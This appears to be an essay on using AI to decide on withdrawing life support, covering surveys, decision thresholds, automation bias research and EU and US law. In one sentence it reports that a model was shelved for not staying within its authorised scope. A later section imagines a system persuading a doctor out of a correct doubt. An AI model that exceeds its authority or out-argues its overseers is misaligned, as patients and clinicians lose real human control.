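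*Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38 clinicians who treat critically ill patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. About 65% thought AI forecasts could help in discussions about withdrawing life support, and the benefit they chose most often was less variation between decisions (58%). However, 87% worried that people would rely on the forecasts too much, and 58% worried that families would mistrust them. In written answers, clinicians stressed that AI should support the decision, not determine it. This is a conference abstract about a small group, more than a third of them trainees, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

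### What disapproval can justify

Disapproval of the robot doctor could be prejudice. In Andy's story, the human and the robot make the same forecast and the same decision, but people approve of the robot less. Similarly, hospitals would not accept a patient's dislike of foreign doctors as evidence that those doctors make worse decisions. If the aversion comes from unfamiliarity, it should fade as people get used to medical AI.

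There is little sign so far that patients' attitudes to medical AI are changing. The European Patients' Forum (EPF, 2026) reports that patients' views of AI in 2025 were broadly consistent with its smaller surveys in 2021 and 2023, although AI improved greatly in those years. In 2025, 72% were comfortable with AI analysing tests and scans, but only 42% with it recommending medicines or changes in treatment. These surveys were not about life support, and many patients may have had little direct experience of medical AI, so attitudes could still change.

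The disapproval could also be a reasonable judgment about machines. In the early experiments, nobody told participants that the robot was as reliable as the human doctor, so they had to rely on what they knew about machines in general. Current models can miss the one unusual detail that should change the answer, so it is sensible to doubt a machine's judgment, especially if the decision cannot be reversed. When the researchers briefly described the robot as competent, most of the gap for turning the ventilator off disappeared, which probably would not have happened if the disapproval were a fixed prejudice.

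But this defence does not fully justify the participants' ratings. Doubts about the robot are a good reason to have someone check its decision, not to think the decision is wrong. If a careful check showed that Andy would never wake up and would not want to stay on a ventilator, it would be odd to keep him on it just because a robot had reached that conclusion first.

Public disapproval can matter even when it is mistaken, because doctors need families to trust them. If Ruth's husband believes a machine decided that his wife should die, he may refuse to discuss ending life support, suspect the hospital of saving money, or regret his agreement for years. A hospital has good reason to avoid these harms. If a human decision-maker would prevent them and patients would fare nearly as well, public disapproval is a good argument for having one.

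The argument becomes weaker as the harm from following it grows. If a much more accurate system would prevent doctors from withdrawing treatment from people who could recover, not using it would mean that some patients die to spare other people's feelings about machines. It would then be better to show families the evidence of its accuracy and let those who still object ask for a decision made without it.

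A hospital can't assume that relatives who disapprove of an AI doctor won't be swayed by its recommendation. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants compared their own moral judgments with an AI's. Some called its decisions tyrannical and ruthless, but people who dealt with a model that gave reasons tried to take a more rational stance.

The council members agreed most strongly, at 4.48 out of 5, that all patients should be told how AI is used. A hospital could keep families' trust by not telling them about the AI, since they can't object to something they don't know about, but the council would have strongly opposed this. If hospitals use trust as a reason for their policy on AI, they have to tell families about it and accept that some will trust them less.

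## Letting a system decide on its own

Ruth's four weeks are over. She opens her eyes but does not follow instructions. Her husband is unsure what to do, and her daughter wants to continue life support. Suppose the hospital has a system that estimates Ruth's outlook and what she would want, and has authorized it to order that life support be stopped. A nurse would still give the drugs and stop the ventilator, but no doctor or relative would have to agree.

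No country seems close to letting a machine make end-of-life decisions on its own. The theologian Jones writes in *Why dying can't be left to machines alone* that no jurisdiction lets an autonomous AI perform assisted dying, and that where the practice is legal, clinicians must assess the patient and answer for the act. But some people in the industry are preparing for medical systems with little supervision. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026), whose corresponding author works for the testing company Natera, says that AI agents may soon take part in medical decisions "with limited or no real-time human oversight".

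### The case for full delegation

If every hospital used the same system, the decision about Ruth would no longer depend on where the ambulance took her or who was on duty. Prince and colleagues add that software is much easier to check for bias than people, who may not know they are biased.

However, a shared system also spreads its mistakes. A doctor who underestimates recovery from one kind of brain injury harms her own patients, and a colleague may notice. If 200 hospitals use a system with the same fault, it harms patients in all of them, and none will have better results that would reveal the problem.

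The system also works at all hours and applies the same rule at four on a Sunday morning as on Monday afternoon, so a patient who would hate being on a ventilator would not have to spend a weekend on one while her doctors were too busy to meet. But an extra weekend of treatment usually does far less harm than a mistaken death. Constant availability is more useful for checking on Ruth every day and alerting her doctors to changes, and the system needs no authority over her treatment to do that.

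Prince and colleagues cite research in which families prolonged treatment out of guilt, religious belief or unreasonable hope. A system feels no guilt, and if it made the decision, Ruth's husband would never have to wonder whether he had ended his wife's life. It would also end his argument with his daughter. But if the two people who knew Ruth best disagree about what she would want, the system should be less sure of its own estimate.

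Staff might be relieved too. Prince and colleagues report that deciding about futility and rationing without clear criteria causes moral distress and burnout. Moral distress usually means distress at taking part in something one thinks is wrong but cannot prevent. A clear rule might reduce it for the doctors who now make these decisions, but might increase it for a nurse who had to stop Ruth's ventilator on an order she disagreed with and could not challenge. Nobody can say which effect would be larger, because no hospital is known to have tried this. Doctors could also adopt clear criteria themselves, and they can already ease the burden on a husband by making a recommendation that he only has to accept.

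The argument from accuracy is harder to answer. Suppose that out of 1,000 decisions to stop treatment, doctors would be wrong about 50 and the system about 20. Leaving the decision to doctors would then lead to 30 more deaths, and anyone who favored doing so would have to explain what justified them. But nobody has shown such a difference, and it would be hard to measure. A prediction of death can lead doctors to stop treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction. Nor can anyone ask a patient who has died whether she wanted to continue.

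### When the system should stop treatment

To decide on its own, the system needs a rule. Let *p* be the probability that Ruth, if she knew her outlook, would want to stop treatment. Let *D* be the harm of a death she did not want, and *C* the harm of treatment she did not want.

If the system stops treatment, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *D*. If it continues, the expected harm is *p* × *C*. Stopping does less expected harm when (1 − *p*) × *D* < *p* × *C*, which rearranges to:

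*p* > *D* / (*D* + *C*)

If an unwanted death is nine times as bad as unwanted treatment, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. At *p* = 0.8, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from stopping and 0.8 from continuing, so the system should continue even though Ruth would probably want to stop. At *p* = 0.95, the expected harm is 0.45 from stopping and 0.95 from continuing, so it should stop.

| How many times worse an unwanted death is than unwanted treatment | Stop when *p* is above |
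|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.50 |
| 4 times | 0.80 |
| 9 times | 0.90 |
| 19 times | 0.95 |
| 99 times | 0.99 |

Researchers can estimate *p* from data and partly check the estimates. If a model gives 100 people who still have capacity a *p* of 0.9, about 90 should say they would want to stop. No such check exists for *D* and *C*. No number of patient records could show whether an unwanted death is nine times as bad as unwanted treatment or four times. The ratio can also vary between patients, because *D* is probably smaller for someone with only days to live, and *C* grows with every month of treatment.

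In a July 2026 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, the physicians James Weinstein, who also works for Microsoft, and Ogan Gurel make a similar point about ordinary medicine. An AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive heart procedure for a retired teacher, but medication better suited the patient's main goals of avoiding a long recovery and staying well enough to visit grandchildren. The program had no information about the patient's priorities, though it had made no medical mistake.

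A hospital could survey people about *D* and *C*, much as Prince and colleagues suggest surveying local communities about when treatment is worth giving. But suppose half the public thinks an unwanted death is four times as bad and the other half thinks it is 19 times as bad. At *p* = 0.9, the first half would stop Ruth's treatment and the second would continue it. The average ratio, 11.5, gives a threshold of 0.92, which reflects neither group's view. Someone would still have to decide whose view should govern Ruth's treatment.

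It also matters whom the hospital asks. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, which modelled the choices of 36 Dutch intensive care doctors, cites similar experiments in which the general public was more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawing treatment. When the Dutch doctors chose between continuing and withdrawing treatment, a patient's probable unwillingness to live with disability counted roughly as much as being 27 years older, a trade-off that none of them may have intended. A system trained to copy these doctors would apply that trade-off to Ruth even though no one had defended it.

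### What waiting is worth

The formula compares stopping now with continuing indefinitely, but Ruth's doctors can also treat her for another four weeks and then decide. Waiting can be better even when *p* is above the threshold, because they can still stop treatment later but can never undo a death.

If doctors stopped treatment for 100 patients like Ruth, each with a *p* of 0.92, they would cause eight unwanted deaths, a total harm of 8 × 9 = 72. If they waited four weeks, 92 patients would receive treatment they would not want. Counting each patient's four weeks as a tenth of *C* gives a harm of 9.2. If new evidence in those weeks identified four of the eight who would want to live, and the doctors then stopped treatment for the other 96, there would be four unwanted deaths, a harm of 36. The total harm of waiting would be 45.2.

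Waiting would be worthwhile in this example even if it identified only two of the eight patients. It would stop being worthwhile if the next four weeks would identify only one more patient, because they would prevent a harm of 9 but cause a harm of 9.2.

Some research protocols already require a wait. *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)* describes a trial in which a specialist must make a formal prognosis before doctors may withdraw life support for a presumed poor outcome. The specialist waits at least 72 hours after the patient joins the trial, when sedatives should no longer affect the assessment, and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. The protocol separates the prognosis from the decision, whereas Ruth's hospital would have one system make both.

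Waiting is also risky, because Ruth might start breathing on her own, as Karen Ann Quinlan did, and her husband would then face a decision about a feeding tube instead. Developers could let the system choose to wait, but they would have to estimate how much it was likely to learn by waiting, and there is still little evidence on late recovery.

### Pressure from costs and shortages

*Involuntary Withdrawal* (Smolenski, 2023) describes RD, a 32-year-old man with severe COVID pneumonia who depended on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. A committee turned him down for a lung transplant, which left him with almost no prospect of leaving intensive care. He was awake, had the capacity to make his own medical decisions, and thought his life in hospital was good. His doctors considered further treatment futile. They also thought it unfair, because the hospital was turning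 away other patients who needed ECMO, about 90% of whom would die.

Ethics consultants met RD, who was alarmed to learn that doctors might disconnect him without his consent. The hospital's ethics committee, which included members of the community, refused to allow it, largely because he had the capacity to make his own medical decisions. He died a few weeks later when a clot formed in the machine.

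A system could have reached the opposite decision because of one number in its settings. Let *K* be the harm that continuing treatment does to other patients. Stopping then does less expected harm when *p* is above (*D* − *K*) / (*D* + *C*). With *D* at 9 and *C* at 1, a *K* of 2 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. If RD's machine could have saved one of the patients the hospital turned away, *K* could have been as high as 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which would have lowered the threshold to 0.09. With two such patients, the threshold would have been below zero, and the system would have disconnected him even though he said he wanted to live.

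Jones worries that hospitals could offer machine-assisted dying to disabled, elderly or poor people as a cheap alternative to proper care. Doctors face the same pressure and do not always admit it, so a hospital that published its values for *D*, *C* and *K* would be more open than many are now. But a system that had learned from past decisions might have no separate setting for cost. If full wards had influenced those decisions, the system could repeat the pattern without anyone being able to detect it. In the Dutch experiment, a patient's expected length of stay had no significant effect on the doctors' choices, but this offers limited reassurance because the cases were imaginary and no one was waiting for the bed.

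Georgina Campelia and Thomas Cunningham, commenting on RD's case, suggest that policymakers may be better placed to deal with shortages than the people treating a patient. This seems right for software too. A hospital that must ration ECMO should adopt a public rule before anyone knows whose treatment will end, and should keep *K* out of a calculation that is supposed to be about Ruth.

### Unequal errors

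Applying a single threshold to everyone can also harm different groups in opposite ways, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that 95 of 100 patients in one group would want to stop treatment in Ruth's situation, and 80 of 100 in another. A model that knows only a patient's group gives everyone in the first group a *p* of 0.95 and everyone in the second a *p* of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the system stops treatment for the whole first group, including five people who want to live. It continues treatment for the whole second group, including 80 people who want to stop.

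Doctors also make assumptions about groups, but they can ask Ruth's husband what she was like. A system could ask him too, and his answers might improve its estimate. But it would have to judge whether those answers reflected his memory of Ruth or his own wishes, which is difficult even for people who can see his face.

### Reasons and being heard

In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino argue that unless a robot can explain its reasons for a decision, people cannot assess the decision and so have no grounds for trusting it. A robot might make the best choice and still appear to have acted wrongly. They think this is a particular problem for machines that learn from experience, because even the programmers may be unable to explain what these machines do.

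Prince and colleagues reply that doctors cannot always explain their judgments either, and sometimes make up the reasons afterwards. They think greater accuracy could be worth some loss of transparency. This is a good reply about forecasts, because people have grounds to trust a system whose unexplained forecasts keep turning out right. It works much less well for the decision to stop, because no later event will show whether *D* should have been nine times *C*. People can assess that choice only by hearing the reasons for it.

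Ruth's husband may also feel that someone should listen to him before his wife dies. This is partly practical, since he may know something that is not in her records. But when RD met with the ethics consultants, he could object as well as give them facts, and they could change their minds because of what he said. If a system only recorded the husband's answers and adjusted *p*, he could give evidence but could not argue that a threshold of 0.9 was wrong.

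A man with no close relatives, who distrusted doctors, might sign a directive asking for a system to decide. His consent would answer the objection that he had a right to be judged by a person, but it would not make the system more accurate. Prince and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which most patients would rather have a surrogate they chose, even knowing that the surrogate is less accurate. Respect for their autonomy may then rule out using AI in the surrogate's place. Ruth expressed no view on the matter, so the hospital cannot claim she consented.

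### Who would be responsible

Suppose the system orders the end of Ruth's treatment, and a month later her husband finds a letter from her asking for a full year of treatment after any brain injury. The developer blames the hospital's records. The hospital points out that it bought an approved product, and the nurse says she followed an order.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Alaieri and Vellino distinguish between causing an outcome, having a task as part of one's role, and being the one others should praise or blame. The system caused Ruth's death and had the task of deciding, but it is hard to see what blaming it would achieve. Alaieri and Vellino report Deborah Johnson's argument that no one person can be responsible for an autonomous machine's actions if nobody can fully predict them. They themselves think that more of the responsibility falls on the machine when it has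 learned its rules from experience.

A hospital that hands decisions over to a system is responsible for doing so, even if it cannot predict each decision. If it knows that the system is wrong in 2% of cases and uses it for 500 patients, it has accepted about ten wrong decisions without knowing which ones they will be. Legislators could make the hospital or the developer pay for each wrong decision.

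Ruth's husband is owed more than compensation. He would want someone who had thought about Ruth to explain their decision to him, and under full delegation there would be no such person. The manager who approved the system might never have heard of her. Human procedures can have a similar fault. Prince and colleagues note the criticism that sending a dispute to an ethics committee only moves the decision from one group of doctors to another. But Ruth's husband could at least ask the committee's members to explain their decision.

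*Six Interventions* proposes that developers have the system record its ethical reasoning and that they state explicitly when people can override it. For Ruth, those conditions might include an objection from a relative or a *p* close to the threshold. These precautions are sensible, but they would return most of the difficult cases to people and leave the system with the easy ones, where it is least useful. The system would also have to respect the limits on its authority. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

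### A system that advises and a doctor who signs

One compromise is for the system to recommend and a doctor to sign, but this protects Ruth only if the doctor would refuse to sign a wrong recommendation. Recent experiments suggest that doctors often accept a system's wrong advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training on AI, diagnosed six invented cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the doctors, the researchers had put errors in three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors given the flawed set scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14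 points. Because the errors affected only three cases, the drop in those cases was probably closer to 28 points.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examines disagreements between doctors and a language model. When the doctor was initially wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was initially right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Doctors resisted 35% of the model's wrong answers that came with a supporting citation, compared with 92% of those without one. This gap may exaggerate the effect of citations, because the doctors judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already believed the answer were probably more likely to say that it did.

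Nobody has measured these rates for decisions about life support. If they applied, and a system wrongly recommended stopping treatment for 50 patients whose doctors would have continued it, the doctors would sign about 18 of the orders. If each recommendation came with a convincing reference, they would sign about 33.

Explanations may not help much. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. Experience helps more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

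There is also evidence that doctors can resist an AI's recommendations. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a member of the research team playing the nurse, and a display of AI drug-dose recommendations that the researchers had invented. Doctors said they would stop the system from automatically giving 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% in the paper's summary also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

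But the unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made doctors more likely to stop them. A wrong recommendation to end Ruth's treatment would have no such warning sign, because her records would look much like those of patients who would want to stop treatment.

Results from real clinics are mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's content into their notes. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a month-long randomised experiment, giving patients access to a chatbot before their appointments shifted doctors' decisions towards its advice. The paper links the direction of that advice to developers' fear of legal liability. Ruth's husband could influence her doctors in a similar way if he brought a chatbot's answer to a meeting. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a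 review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten of them, and also reports that some clinicians trusted AI too little.

Better design can reduce the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors considered six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a coloured warning light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The light would be less useful in Ruth's case. Three models can check a diagnosis against medical knowledge, but if all three rated ending her treatment as correct, that might only reflect a shared view of disability.

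The Dutch system shows a doctor her colleagues' likely choices instead of a recommendation. Its developers hope this leaves more room for judgment, but admit that it could reinforce the majority's opinion. In one example, a doctor who wanted to continue treatment would see that only 9% of her colleagues would have done the same.

A hospital could instead have the doctor record her own decision before she sees the system's recommendation, and continue treatment for the time being if the two differ. Some patients would then receive unwanted treatment for longer, but that is probably justified if an unwanted death is nine times as bad. The doctor would also need enough time to think and the authority to reject the recommendation. *From model failure to system harm* cites researchers who argue that a clinician's presence is not meaningful oversight without these.

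### When the system argues back

Before signing, the doctor might question the system, and she might lose the argument even if she was right. In June 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, reported that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert human persuaders (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). This held even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. In a final study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

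The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. All the conversations were in writing and none concerned a patient, so the results may not carry over to bedside conversations. But if Ruth's doctor typed a doubt about stopping, a system could answer in seconds with a dozen studies that she could not check before the family meeting. A hospital could limit the system to short replies and to sources the doctor has time to read.

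### What the law and professional rules require

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) accepts that AI may work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks", but always under human accountability. Deciding whether Ruth would rather die is not a well-defined task. The statement, which replaced a 2019 version, is professional guidance and does not legally bind hospitals.

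American state laws cover parts of the problem. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has required a doctor or other qualified professional, not an AI, to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. It does not cover doctors' decisions at the bedside. Since September 2025, Texas's SB 1188 has allowed practitioners to use AI for recommendations on diagnosis and treatment if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Illinois has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions since August 2025, but only in psychotherapy.

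The EU's AI Act is broader. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, stop the system, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to make each decision. These duties were due to start in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which would probably include a system like the one in Ruth's hospital, and in August 2026 for other high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the first date to August 2028 and the second to December 2027.

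European data protection law has been in effect longer and is stricter. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When the decision uses health data, exceptions require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Ruth never consented, so a European hospital probably could not let the system decide about her unless its country passed such a law.

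A decision might still fall under Article 22 even if a doctor signs it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The same reasoning could apply if a doctor signed whatever the system recommended, though the court was not considering hospitals.
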